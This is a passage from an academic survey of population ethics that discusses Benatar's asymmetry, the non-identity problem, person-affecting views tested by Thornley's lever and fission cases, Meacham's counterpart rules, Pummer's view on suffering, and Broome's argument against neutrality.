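He gives the same explanation each time. Misery is bad and its absence is better, so we have reasons to avoid and regret it. The absence of happiness is no worse than its presence if nobody misses out, so we have no reason to regret it.

Rival accounts have trouble explaining all four rows. Boonin combines a symmetrical account of value with a principle that it is wrong, other things equal, to choose an option that results in an actual person for whom we made things worse. Benatar agrees that this explains the duties but says it conflicts with the other rows. If a happy child's absence is worse, judged by that child's interests, it is no longer strange to have a child for the child's sake or to regret not having had one. He also asks why the principle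 covers people for whom we make things worse but not people for whom we make things better. The complaint-based theory discussed earlier left the same question open.

Rivka Weinberg suspects that Benatar's conclusion is right but rejects his argument for it. She points out that interests depend on existence, so declining to create a happy person sets back nobody's interests. Benatar's reply resembles the earlier objection about gratitude. He says she considers only what happens if we fail in the supposed duty to create happy people, and ignores the happy person who would benefit if we fulfilled it.

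Harman offers a simpler explanation of the judgements, which is that we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. She thinks that when we rightly decline to create someone who would have suffered horribly, we mistake the rightness of our choice for something good in the resulting situation. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this explanation incomplete, because we also have a much stronger reason to give an existing person decades of happiness than to create someone who would enjoy them. Benatar can explain that difference by saying that only the existing person would miss out if we did neither. But Chappell's modest partiality towards people who exist anyway would also explain it, without implying that anyone harmed Ruth.

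Other critics deny some of the judgements. Brill suggests that perhaps we should regret that happy people were not created, and a total utilitarian would regret an empty planet that could have been full of them. Their absence may be a loss even though we don't grieve for them as we grieve for somebody who has died.

Whatever their other faults, Frick's conditional reasons and Spencer's stable actualism both imply the procreation asymmetry without Benatar's table, and neither counts the pin-prick as a decisive reason against having Ruth. Piller adds that Benatar's view doesn't fit the asymmetry as most people understand it, which is that we may have happy children and may also decline to. Benatar explains the freedom to decline by denying that pleasure is any advantage over never existing, but this leaves no benefit to the child that could justify having it.

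### Pleasure that makes up for pain

Within a life, we constantly accept pain for the sake of something better. McMahan's *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024) treats this as a reason to doubt any view on which goods cannot offset evils when we create someone. McMahan is answering Christopher Belshaw, who opposes procreation and argues that pleasures give us no reason to produce them unless somebody desires them. Yet Belshaw accepts that it is rational to undergo a debilitating operation for a longer life with greater goods in it. McMahan sees no argument for thinking that goods can make up for evils in that case but never when we decide whether to create someone. He would accept only the weak asymmetry, and he concludes that procreation is generally permissible.

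In his reply to Weinberg, Benatar suggests that it may be reasonable to balance harms against benefits within a life, but that avoiding harm takes priority when we create one. One difference is that patients can consent to an operation, while Ruth could not consent to the pin-prick. But parents have their children vaccinated without the children's consent, and most of us think the benefit to the child justifies the needle.

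Draper accepts all four of Benatar's claims and still rejects his conclusion. On her account, pain is bad whether or not the person who would feel it ever exists, but pleasure has value only on the condition that the person exists at some time. Whether Ruth's pleasure has value then depends on which outcome is actual, so the two outcomes come with different standards. If we rank them only by the standards they share, we count her pain and ignore her pleasure, and Benatar is right. Draper prefers to apply each set of standards in turn:

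1. If Ruth exists, both her pain and her pleasure count, and existing is much better.
2. If she never exists, only the pain counts, and never existing is better.

Since the rankings conflict, Draper concludes that the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. She prefers this method mainly because the alternative contradicts common sense about excellent lives. That won't persuade Benatar, who thinks common sense is biased on this subject. But a critic can still show that his four claims lead to his conclusion only with a further rule about how to combine them.

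Draper's result gives less reason than the total view does to regret a future that never happens. The absence of that future would be neither worse nor better than its presence as far as the interests of its possible inhabitants go. She does think there are impersonal reasons to favour the existence of a happy person, which concern making the world more perfect.

### Are actual lives much worse than we think?

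Everything so far would apply even to Ruth, whose life could hardly have gone better. Benatar also argues that actual human lives go badly. The table establishes only that coming into existence is a harm, and this quality-of-life argument is used with it to show how great the harm is. The argument is also meant to count against procreation by itself, even for people who think that pleasure can make up for pain.

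Benatar begins by arguing that most people overestimate how well their lives are going. They have an optimism bias, so they recall good experiences more readily than bad ones. When something bad happens, their assessment of their lives falls and then returns close to where it was, even if their situation hasn't improved. They also compare themselves with others, and so tend to overlook harms that everyone suffers. Benatar then lists what these assessments leave out, from daily hunger and tiredness to severe pain, assault, disease and early death. He cites a report that over 116 million Americans have pain lasting for weeks to years.

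Finally, Benatar appeals to risk. Even if most lives are good, any child might suffer terribly, and parents take that chance on the child's behalf. He compares this to Russian roulette. If the table is right, every child is harmed by being born, so the gun is fully loaded, but he thinks procreation would be morally problematic even if the gun were only partly loaded.

Harman thinks Benatar gives us reason to worry that our lives are worse than we suppose, but doesn't show that they are bad overall. She says that hunger and tiredness are often neutral or even pleasant, and that loving relationships or rewarding work can be valuable enough to easily outweigh many ordinary discomforts. She thinks even a life cut short by cancer may be well worth living.

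Saul Smilansky points out that people report more happiness in the societies where we would expect it, which suggests that their reports reflect something real. Benatar replies that we would see the same pattern if people everywhere overestimated their welfare from different starting points. He is right that the pattern doesn't rule out a general illusion, but the illusion would also have to be large to support his conclusion. If people rate their lives at 60 on a scale where zero is neutral, and they all overestimate by 20, their lives are still at 40.

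Smilansky also takes the rarity of suicide as evidence that life is good. One of Benatar's answers is that a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting. Someone already alive has an interest in going on living, which only severe harm can outweigh, whereas someone who never exists has no interest in starting to live. For example, he thinks that being born without a limb is enough to make a life not worth starting, but not enough to make it worth ending.

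### A future with almost no suffering

Suppose the 10^20 lives in Thomas's Good Future were all like Ruth's. Nobody would be miserable, so we wouldn't have to ask whether some people's happiness could make up for the wretched lives of others.

The quality-of-life argument would lose nearly all its force, because we could stipulate that the inhabitants judged their lives accurately and that none of them faced a serious risk. Any remaining force would depend on how demanding a standard we use. Benatar defends measuring lives against perfection rather than against what is humanly possible, and he complains that even the best human lives are short and human understanding is meagre. Ruth's life also falls short by that standard. But a life can fall short of perfection and still be extremely good, and it is hard to see why somebody who thinks that pleasure can make up for pain should regret such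 a life.

The table would still count against creating each of these people, though only slightly, since the harm to each would be a pin-prick. Whether the total is also slight depends on whether such harms add up across people. Piller notes that on this kind of view benefits to others can sometimes outweigh the harm of creating someone. The earlier example of a forgone future included gains of 8 × 10^10 units to people who exist anyway. Spread over 10^20 new lives, those gains come to

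8 × 10^10 ÷ 10^20 = 8 × 10^−10 units per life.

If 50 units correspond to eighty happy years, this equals about a twenty-fifth of a second of happiness. A pin-prick presumably outweighs that. So if we add up the pin-pricks and give the new people's happiness no weight against them, the harm of creating this nearly perfect future outweighs all the good it does for the eight billion people alive today. One could deny that tiny harms to different people add up this way, but nothing in the table supports that denial.

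### No pain at all, and no people at all

If Ruth had never felt the pin-prick, her life would have contained nothing bad. Benatar writes, in a passage quoted by Campbell Brown, that such a life "is neither a harm nor a benefit", and on his view we should have no preference between it and never existing. This follows from the table, because without pain, never existing has no advantage over existing, and pleasure does not give existing an advantage either. The same would hold for a whole future of painless lives. Its absence would not be a loss to the people who would have lived in it, nor would it spare them any harm.

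Brown argues that this commitment leads to dubious verdicts when we compare more than two options. For example, one painless life might contain a single pleasant day, and another a thousand years of joy. On this view, neither is better than never existing, yet the long life is surely much better than the short one for anyone who lives it.

A life without any harm is also rarer than it sounds. "Pain" in the table stands for every harm, so a person who never suffered but died against her will would still have an entry in the top left cell. Benatar remarks that if death counts as a serious harm, nobody escapes all serious harms. Only people who never died, or for whom death was no misfortune, could have the kind of life he regards with indifference.

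Benatar thinks it would be better if humans and other species became extinct, because the longer sentient life continues, the more suffering there will be. He means that people should stop having children, not that anyone should kill those who already exist. Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argue that his reasoning also implies that existing people would be better off dead, since the dead feel no pain and are not around to miss any pleasure. Benatar replies that death can deprive the person who was alive, and he relies on the difference between starting a life and continuing it. On his view, Ruth's parents ought not to have created her, but now that she exists she has good reason to go on living.

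### Desires that nobody needs to have

Christoph Fehige reaches a similar position from a theory of desire. In their preface to *Preferences*, the volume that contains his paper, Fehige and Ulla Wessels (1998) say they share the belief that morality is in essence all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that creating a preference and satisfying it adds no value, because, other things equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good. He calls this antifrustrationism.

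If satisfaction only cancels a want, what can make a life go worse is frustration. Suppose for simplicity that all preferences matter equally, and count −1 for each frustrated one:

| | Satisfied preferences | Frustrated preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets everything she wants | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets everything but one | 999 | 1 | −1 |

The results match Benatar's. A life without frustration is no better than never existing, and a life with a single frustration is slightly worse. If Ruth wanted to avoid the pin-prick, her life belongs in the bottom row.

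Fehige's antifrustrationism treats a new desire the same way whether it belongs to a new person or to someone already alive. It therefore needs no special rule for people who never exist, and it avoids the mixture of standards that Piller finds in Benatar's argument. It also explains why a lack of pleasure is bad for existing people, since they want pleasure and going without it frustrates that desire. Li's example of Mary fits the doctrine well, because a free lifetime supply of a drug seemed to give her no reason to acquire a craving for it.

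A later online essay, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, applies a related idea to replacing someone's attitudes with ones that are easier to satisfy. This manipulation would be worse for the person on what the essay calls preference-affecting views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating new preferences that are satisfied. A theory that counted every satisfied desire as a benefit might recommend it.

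But antifrustrationism fits cravings better than happiness. Suppose you hear music you had never wanted to hear, and it delights you for an hour. An antifrustrationist has to say either that the music satisfied a desire you already had, perhaps a general desire for pleasure, or that it left you no better off. McMahan's reply to Belshaw suggests a further difficulty. Someone may not want something because she wrongly believes it would do her no good, but she still has a reason to pursue it. If some things are good for us whether or not we want them, then the joys of Ruth's life did more than satisfy wants she would not otherwise have had, and the bottom row of the table omits most of her life.

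## A happier child in place of a less happy one

The couple have so far been choosing between a child and no child. Suppose instead that they are going to have exactly one child and can only choose which. In an example of Thornley's, Amy's life would be barely good and Bobby's would be wonderful:

| | Create Amy | Create Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | 1 | — |
| Bobby | — | 100 |

Most people think we ought to create Bobby rather than Amy, but it is hard to find anybody for whom that would be better. Amy wouldn't benefit, since she would never exist. Many defenders of person-affecting views also hold that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, in which case being created isn't better for Bobby either. If one outcome can be better than another only by being better for somebody, then creating Bobby is no better than creating Amy.

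This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, the child has a hard life, though one worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, her child would have had a much better life. But that child would have been a different person. The child she had could only have had this start or never existed, which is a problem for our first thought that she gave her child a bad start.

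Thornley calls person-affecting views narrow if they permit us to create Amy and wide if they require us to create Bobby. Both kinds permit us to create nobody when the only alternative is to create one happy person.

### Why the problem affects nearly everyone in the far future

A couple's choice of which child to have bears on how we think about the long run, because large choices also change who is born, as Bostrom pointed out. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives an example about climate policy. In it, cutting carbon emissions would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people now alive, but would mean much higher welfare for the trillions who live two centuries from now and later. It would also change when people conceive, and these changes would add up until the population with the cuts and the population without them had nobody in common.

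Suppose we don't cut emissions, and the people of the future have lives that are good overall. They can't complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed if we had cut emissions. Everyone alive today is slightly better off. Yet most of us think we should have cut emissions because of the welfare of future people.

The same is true of Thomas's Good Future. If two versions of it differ because of something we do this century, practically none of the 10^20 people in one will exist in the other. On a narrow view, we have no reason to prefer the happier version for its inhabitants' sake, as long as everyone in the less happy version would also have a good life.

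### A third option

Philosophers long regarded the narrow verdict as unacceptable, but Thornley lists eight who now accept it, including Spencer, Melinda Roberts and David Boonin. The verdict is easier to accept if we imagine talking to Amy, because she has a life worth living and we could not have given her a better one.

Even if we accept the verdict, we still need to explain why it is true, and some explanations also support implausible conclusions. Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, argues that Boonin's reasoning would also permit us to create a person whose life was not worth living instead of a different person whose life would be well worth living. This objection applies to Boonin's argument but not to every narrow view. Anyone who accepts the whole procreation asymmetry has a separate reason not to create a bad life.

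Thornley thinks narrow views face a harder problem when we can also create both people:

| | Amy alone | Bobby alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 1 | — | 10 |
| Bobby | — | 100 | 10 |

Without the option in the last column, a narrow view permits either of the other two. Thornley argues that defenders of the view must accept something implausible, whatever they conclude about the three options together.

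They could hold that we may still create Amy alone. But creating both would be better for Amy, give Bobby a good life and make the two equally well off. We would therefore be free to choose an option that is worse for Amy, the only person in it, than an alternative that harms nobody by comparison. A defender could point out that creating both would leave Bobby at 10 when he could have been at 100. Thornley replies that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, but not to create Amy alone, which would leave Bobby with no life at all. We would have to tell Amy that we kept her at 1 because making her better off meant creating Bobby, whose life would have been good but could have been better.

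They could instead hold that we may create both. This would lower Bobby from 100 to 10 in order to create Amy with a mediocre life. That would clearly be wrong if the only other option were Bobby alone, and it is hard to see how adding the option of creating Amy alone at 1 could make it acceptable. Critics often complain that the total view allows us to make particular people worse off to create more people. Here even the total view forbids it, because two lives at 10 add up to only 20, compared with 100 for Bobby alone. A defender might reply that Bobby's existence depends on our choice when Amy alone is an option. But if we do create Bobby, it matters to him whether he gets 100 or 10, even if we could have left him uncreated.

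If neither of those options is permissible, we have to create Bobby alone. But creating Amy alone was permissible before we could create both, so adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made another option wrong. Thornley compares this to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter told him there was also cherry.

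This result is the easiest of the three to accept on a narrow view. A new kind of pie doesn't change anything about the apple or blueberry pie, but the option of creating both children changes what we could have done for Amy. She has no complaint about being created at welfare level 1 if that was the only level possible, but she does if we could have created her at level 10. Bobby would have a much larger complaint if we created both, so creating him alone is the only option that leaves no one with a complaint.

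Thornley responds to this reply by asking for whose sake we would be switching to Bobby. It can't be for Amy's, because she would lose a good life and get nothing in return. If it were for Bobby's, we would have been required to create him when there were only two options. That leaves switching for nobody's sake, which is the kind of impersonal reason that person-affecting views were supposed to avoid. A complaint theorist could answer that we can avoid wronging people without benefiting them, as when we decline to create a miserable child. But unlike that child, Amy would have a good life. The difficulty is one form of a wider problem about improvable lives, meaning good lives that we could have made better.

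In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham gives a general defence of letting added options change what we may do. His main argument is that we have to allow such changes if we want to keep all our intuitions about Parfit's mere addition paradox, in which three plausible judgements about adding people conflict. He also notes that, described in enough detail, an outcome in which we could have done more for Amy isn't the same as one in which we couldn't. He doesn't rely on this point, since it would leave any ban on such changes with nothing to forbid.

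### Matching people across outcomes

Wide views avoid this three-way problem, because they already require us to create Bobby when there are two options. Their defenders have to explain this requirement without appealing to total welfare. Hare argues that having the less happy child is worse for "your child", meaning whichever child you have. Frick adds a rule to his conditional reasons. When we choose between possible people, the rule favours creating the person for whom we can better satisfy the relevant standard.

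In Meacham's theory, an option harms a person by however much their welfare falls short of the highest level they have under any available option. If they don't exist under an option, their level counts as zero. We add up the harm to everyone who exists under each option, and an option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm. This produces the procreation asymmetry. Having a happy child does no harm, because the child is at its highest level, and having no child does no harm either, so both are permissible. Having a miserable child at −80 does 80 units of harm, because the child's level would be zero if it didn't exist, so it is impermissible.

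By itself, the method permits the 14-year-old to have her child, because either child would be at its highest level. Meacham therefore changes how we identify people across outcomes. He borrows from David Lewis the idea that what could have happened to you depends on what happens to your counterparts, the people in other possible worlds who resemble you in the relevant ways. For moral purposes, Meacham chooses counterparts by four rules:

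1. Each person has at most one counterpart in another outcome, and no two people share one.
2. We match people who already exist with individuals who have the same history up to the time of the choice.
3. We match as many people as possible.
4. If several matchings remain, we use one that gives the least harm.

Since neither of the girl's possible children exists yet, the third rule matches them with each other. In Meacham's version of the case, a child she had now would have a welfare of 5, and a child she had later would have a welfare of 10. Having a child now therefore does 5 units of harm, so she ought to wait.

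Applied to Thornley's three options, the rules give these results:

| Option | Harm |
|---|---|
| Amy alone | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Bobby alone | 0 |
| Both | 100 − 10 = 90 |

Only one person in the last row has a counterpart at 100, so the harm there is 90 rather than 180. We must create Bobby alone, just as when there are two options. If we could also create nobody, that would do no harm either, so we would be free to choose it.

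The obvious objection is that Amy could never have had Bobby's life, so the 99 units don't measure anything she lost. Meacham allows that somebody might call the result merely "person-affecting-ish". He also makes plausible verdicts one of his tests for a good way of matching people, so we should expect his method to give the verdict most people want, and the fact that it does so doesn't tell us much about why the verdict is right. Pummer raises a related objection to Hare and Frick, which seems to apply to Meacham too. Creating Amy might be worse for the collection "Amy and Bobby", but a collection has no point of view from which to object.

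### One lever or two

Thornley's objection to wide views applies however their defenders explain them. He imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, who will live at level 1. Pulling the right one prevents the existence of Bobby, who would otherwise live at level 100. We decide about the left lever first, and that decision is final before we decide about the right one.

Each pull seems permissible on its own. We may create Amy because her life would be good, and we may decline to create Bobby because nobody has to create happy people. Suppose someone ties the levers together, so that we have to pull both or neither. We then have to choose between creating only Amy and creating only Bobby. On a wide view, we may not pull both, even though the result would be the same as if we had pulled them one after the other.

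A defender could accept that pulling the levers separately is permissible but pulling them when they are tied together is wrong. This position is strange, and it weakens a wide view's verdict about the 14-year-old. Having a child now doesn't normally prevent her from having another at 21, so her situation is more like the separate levers than the tied ones.

The other simple answer is that it is always wrong to create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. But then someone who had Amy decades ago would have to have Bobby. Before advising a friend about having a child, we would need to know which children they had already had and which they had decided not to have. A friend who had once declined to have a child with a welfare level of 101 would not be allowed to have one with a level of 100, however wonderful its life would be. Few people attracted to person-affecting views would welcome this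 result.

A compromise is to make the verdict depend on what the parents knew. If they foresaw both choices, they were really choosing between four plans, and having only Amy was a bad plan. If Bobby became possible only later, they were unlucky but did nothing wrong. This is more plausible, but Thornley thinks the advice to the friend remains hard to accept even if the friend foresaw everything. He also has a short proof that no wide view can avoid the problem entirely:

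1. On a wide view, pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied together.
2. If tying makes no difference, pulling both is also wrong when they are separate. So once we have pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
3. If past choices make no difference either, it is wrong to pull the right lever whether or not we have pulled the left one.
4. Pulling the right lever is declining to create Bobby. So we must create him, which every person-affecting view denies.

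Anyone who holds a wide view must therefore accept that what we are permitted to do depends either on whether someone has tied the levers together or on what we did in the past.

Thornley credits Olle Risberg with a defence of the first possibility. Tying the levers together removes the options of creating both people and creating neither, and perhaps we may create Amy alone only when those options are available. Thornley replies by imagining four buttons, one for each combination. Risberg's proposal would let us press the button for Amy alone even with the button for Bobby alone beside it, and nobody drawn to a wide view would want to permit that. Meacham's method forbids creating Amy alone in this case, because she would again be 99 units below her counterpart. But if we apply his method to one lever at a time, Amy already exists when we reach the second lever, so we match her with herself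 and declining to create Bobby harms nobody. His method therefore gives different verdicts on the same result depending on whether we reach it in one step or two.

The second possibility has a precedent in resolute choice, an approach to decisions made over time. A resolute chooser picks a permissible plan at the start and carries it out, even if some later steps would otherwise be optional. Parents who created Amy as part of a plan to create both children would then have to create Bobby. Thornley doesn't deny that past choices sometimes matter, but he asks for whose sake they would matter here. Amy already exists, and her welfare will be the same whether or not Bobby is created. If we had to create Bobby for his own sake, or for nobody's, we would have to create him even if Amy had never existed.

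This last argument is stronger than the oddity about tying levers. Past choices usually matter because they give someone a claim, as a promise does. A plan to create Bobby gives Amy no claim, and it can't give Bobby one unless possible people already have claims to be created. The defender could still say that the fault lies in the whole plan, with no victim at any step. But this is a concern about how well a series of choices turns out overall, which is hard to distinguish from an impersonal concern.

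### If one person could become two

Both kinds of view depend on distinguishing existing people from people we would add. Thornley tests this distinction with a case in which one person divides. Surgeons could split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each have all of Anna's memories and her character, and her stream of consciousness would continue uninterrupted in both.

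| | No split | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, before any split | 80 | 70 |
| Lefty, after the split | — | 100 |
| Righty, after the split | — | 100 |

Suppose we leave Anna as she is. If Lefty and Righty would have been extra people, only Anna's row has full weight, and she would have lost 10 units from the operation. On a hard view, which never allows good new lives to justify a loss to people who exist anyway, we were right not to operate.

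But the operation looks much better for Anna. If only the left half of her brain survived, Lefty would continue her life in every way that could matter to her, and 70 followed by 100 is better than 80. It is hard to see how this could be worse for her if the right half survived too. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" So if we treat both resulting people as extra, we must reject an option that is good for everybody, including the one person who already exists. Counting only one of them as extra would be arbitrary, because the two halves could be exactly alike.

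Giving each of them half the usual weight is a natural compromise, but Thornley has a second case to test it:

| | No split | Unequal split | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, before any split | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | — | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | — | 10 | 60 |

By the earlier reasoning, the unequal split is better for Anna than no split, since 10 followed by Lefty's 90 is better than 80 and Righty's good life doesn't spoil it. The equal split is better again, with a higher total and no inequality. So the equal split is better for her than no split. At half weight, however, it comes to

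10 + ½ × 60 + ½ × 60 = 70,

which is less than 80.

Thornley concludes that anyone who really cares about Anna should give Lefty and Righty full weight as continuations of her. But this brings back the problems of the total view. Suppose everyone in the world is at the start of a wonderful life, and we could split each of them into a vast number of people with lives barely worth living. If we add up welfare, we must split them if the number of resulting people is large enough.

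He also imagines people who reproduce somewhat like amoebae. Each person divides after seventy years, and one of the two resulting people soon dies while the other lives for another seventy years before dividing again. If humanity avoids extinction, there will be 10^17 wonderful seventy-year stretches of life. The eight billion people alive could make this future more likely by accepting lives barely worth living now. If we maximise expected welfare, they must do so as long as the increase in probability is at least

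8 × 10^9 ÷ 10^17 = 8 × 10^−8,

or about one in twelve million. (Thornley's own figure is ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic that makes no difference to his argument.) Defenders of person-affecting views usually count it as an advantage that they avoid demands of this kind.

So person-affecting views either reject what is good for the people who already exist or make demands much like those of the total view. One could attribute these demands to the assumption that we should add up welfare, or that we should multiply it by small probabilities, but Thornley points out that anyone who holds the total view could drop those assumptions too.

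A better reply is that the amoeba people would be making a sacrifice for their own future, since they are connected to the later people in every way that matters, whereas on the total view, we should make the same sacrifice for strangers who need never exist. Thornley says that this difference matters little to him and that he has no further argument. It would probably matter to many other people, who think it may be reasonable to gamble on a very long life for oneself but quite wrong to impose a similar gamble for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist.

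He argues that if new branches have full weight, we might have to split a happy person instead of relieving somebody else's suffering. That is uncomfortable, but on a view that adds up the welfare of existing people, we might already have to give one happy person many more good years instead of relieving another person's pain, even if nobody divides.

The fission argument therefore weakens a common motive for person-affecting views more than it refutes them. It shows that some unwelcome demands can arise even when we count only the interests of existing people, but not that we have a reason to create Bobby, who would not be a continuation of anybody.

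### Suffering within good lives

Most of this debate treats a life as a single number, but two lives can differ in level because one contains more suffering or because it contains less happiness. Pummer thinks the difference is important. Elsewhere he has argued for adding happy people, but in this paper he leaves the value of outcomes aside and asks only what we must do. He holds that the suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, even if the life would be good overall. The happiness in a life gives us no requiring reason to create it, but it can justify creating it despite the suffering. (He calls this a permitting reason.)

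Suppose Amy would have sixty happy years and six months of suffering, while Bobby would have sixty happy years and no suffering. If the alternative is to create nobody, Amy's happy years justify her six months of suffering. This is how Pummer avoids Benatar's conclusion about the pin-prick. But if we could create Bobby instead, Amy's suffering would bring no additional happiness, so nothing would justify creating her. We may then create Bobby or nobody, but not Amy. This is the wide verdict, and it depends only on a complaint that Amy herself could make.

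Pummer's theory permits us to create either Amy or Bobby if neither would suffer at all, even if Amy would have forty happy years and Bobby sixty. He doubts the intuition that we must create Bobby, because we tend to imagine Amy with the troubles of an ordinary life. He asks us to picture her appearing as an adult on an uninhabited planet, where she is never in pain or even mildly bored, has no unfulfilled desires, and is perfectly content to live for forty years. The example weakens the intuition, but it may weaken it less with Thornley's numbers, where Amy would have one pleasant year and Bobby a hundred.

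In a harder case for Pummer, both would suffer for six months, but Bobby would still have twenty more happy years. Their suffering gives us equally strong reasons against creating each of them, so we again seem free to create Amy. To avoid this conclusion, Pummer adds a principle of silencing. When a person's happiness justifies their suffering, it also weakens the reason against creating them. Bobby's additional twenty years weaken the reason against creating him, but Amy has no additional happiness to weaken the reason against creating her, so we must create Bobby.

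Pummer supports the principle with a case in which Fred will break his toe unless we press a button that also creates Amy, with her sixty happy years and six months of suffering. He thinks we must press it. But six months of suffering are worse than a broken toe, so if the reason against Amy's suffering kept its full strength, we would be permitted to let Fred's toe break.

The silencing principle gives the right verdict about the equal sufferers, but it makes the requirement to create the happier child oddly weak. If Amy and Bobby would each feel only a single pin-prick, we would have to create Bobby, but the reason to do so could be no stronger than the reason against Amy's pin-prick. If creating Bobby would cause somebody who already exists to break a toe, we would no longer have to create him, even with twenty years of happiness at stake. And if neither child would feel a pin-prick, there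 would be no requirement. Yet most people who think we should create the happier child think so because of the twenty years of happiness.

Pummer's theory also faces the lever problem. If Amy and Bobby would be equally happy, but Amy would have six months of suffering and Bobby none, then under this theory we may not pull the tied levers. Yet we may create Amy when the alternative is creating nobody, and later decline to create Bobby.

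### Better lives and more lives

The earlier example of a forgone future had 10^20 people, of whom 99% would be at level 50 and 1% at −20. Suppose that this future is going to happen and we can change it, in ways that also change who exists. If each view adds up whatever welfare it counts, and both the wide and the narrow view include the duty not to create bad lives, the gains are:

| Change | Total view | Wide view | Narrow view |
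|---|---|---|---|
| The good lives are at 60 instead of 50 | 9.9 × 10^20 | 9.9 × 10^20 | 0 |
| Lives at 50 replace the bad ones | 7 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 |
| There are another 10^20 people at 50 | 5 × 10^21 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the wide view gives the same result as the total view because the number of people stays the same. A wide view can therefore be extremely demanding about the long run. The gain in the first row is more than ten billion times the 8 × 10^10 units that existing people had at stake in the earlier example. But on a wide view, this gain matters only if there will be people in the far future whatever we do. Someone with a wide view could have an enormous reason to raise everyone from 50 to 60 but no reason, for those people's sake, to bring about either future instead of extinction.

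Meacham's rules may even count against a larger population. If we had to choose between creating ten billion people at welfare level 60 and twenty billion at 55, the rules would require us to create the ten billion. The larger population would have almost twice the total welfare, but ten billion of its members would each be 5 units worse off than their counterparts in the smaller one. Meacham thinks it a merit of his theory that it forbids trading a small, very happy population for a vast one whose lives are barely worth living, but the same reasoning also forbids this trade, in which everyone would still have a very good life.

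On a narrow view, only the bad lives count, so only the 20 units below zero matter out of the 70 between −20 and 50. That still leaves a gain of 2 × 10^19 units, far more than existing people had at stake. So someone with a narrow view can care a great deal about the long run, mainly because it might go badly. Whether they have much reason to adopt the carbon policy depends on whether an overheated world would contain lives that are bad, or just lives that are less good than other people's would have been.

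Pummer's theory gives a stronger reason in such cases, because it also counts suffering in good lives. He argues that we have a powerful reason to tackle climate change and to avoid various forms of civilisational collapse. He says much the same about vaccines that would lead to people living to 60 instead of different people dying at 40, although the longer lives would probably contain more suffering. If they contained nine months of suffering rather than six, the extra twenty happy years would have to silence more than three months of it for his conclusion to hold. But he finds no moral pressure to colonise space if the only result would be more happiness.

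## Adding people when there are three options

If we can create only Amy or only Bobby, a narrow view permits either choice. A problem arises when we can also create both. Third options cause a similar problem when no child replaces another and we are only deciding whether to add people. They already threaten the claim about value, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

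### Broome's argument against neutrality

Suppose a couple can have no child, a child at welfare level 5, or the same child at level 10, and that the choice affects nobody else. Neutrality might mean that a world with the child is exactly as good as a world without it. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shows why it can't mean this:

1. The world with the child at 5 is as good as the world with no child.
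2. The world with no child is as good as the world with the child at 10.
3. So the world with the child at 5 is as good as the world with the child at 10.

The last line follows because "as good as" is transitive, meaning that if A is as good as B and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. But the line is false, because the same people exist in both worlds and the child is better off in one. Broome concludes that there is at most one welfare level at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as it was, whereas the intuition was that a wide range of levels is neutral.

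A defender can reply that two options may not be equally good even if neither is better than the other. Broome calls such options incommensurate. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. The world where the child has a wellbeing of 10 can then be better than the world where the child has a wellbeing of 5, although neither is better or worse than the world with no child.

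This meaning of neutrality runs into a different problem. Here is Broome's case with invented numbers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Eve | — | 40 | 80 |

B adds Eve at a level within the neutral range, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because Eve gains 40 while Adam loses only 20, and the worse-off person is at 60 instead of 40. So C is not worse than A either, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B.

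Yet C differs from A only in that Adam loses 20 units, which is bad, and Eve exists, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change should together make things worse, but here Eve's existence has cancelled Adam's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy. It can also cancel gains to existing people.

He thinks greed makes neutrality useless for what we needed it to do. Global warming will kill a great many people, and it will also change how many people ever live. We would like to ignore the change in numbers and say that the killing makes warming bad. But the more two populations differ in size, the more harm a greedy neutrality can cancel, so we would probably have to say that warming is neither good nor bad. The same problem arises with Thomas's two futures. Since one has 10^20 future lives and the other has none, extinction might not count as worse even if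 it also deprived everyone now alive of something very valuable.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greed is an acceptable feature of neutrality. On his account, two options are incommensurate when people may differ over which they prefer. If one person may reasonably prefer A to C and another C to A, it isn't surprising that neither is better. This account makes the cancelling less mysterious, but anyone who accepts it still can't use the simple argument that warming is bad because it kills people.

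Broome rejects neutrality as a claim about goodness but allows that it may be true as a claim about responsibility, since a couple who could make the world better by having a child may do nothing wrong if they decline. This version is easy to apply when the options are no child, a child with wellbeing of 5 or a child with wellbeing of 10. As Broome (1996) had noted about a similar example in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, the couple may have the better-off child or no child, but they shouldn't have the worse-off one.

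### Three choices that form a cycle

The mere addition paradox is harder for a theory about what we ought to do. In Parfit's original version, we start with a population of very happy people and add others whose lives are worth living, which harms nobody. We then even out welfare in a way that raises the total. Both steps seem acceptable, but the resulting population is larger, less happy and seemingly worse than the original. If we keep repeating the steps, we reach what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

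Thomas uses a version with three people:
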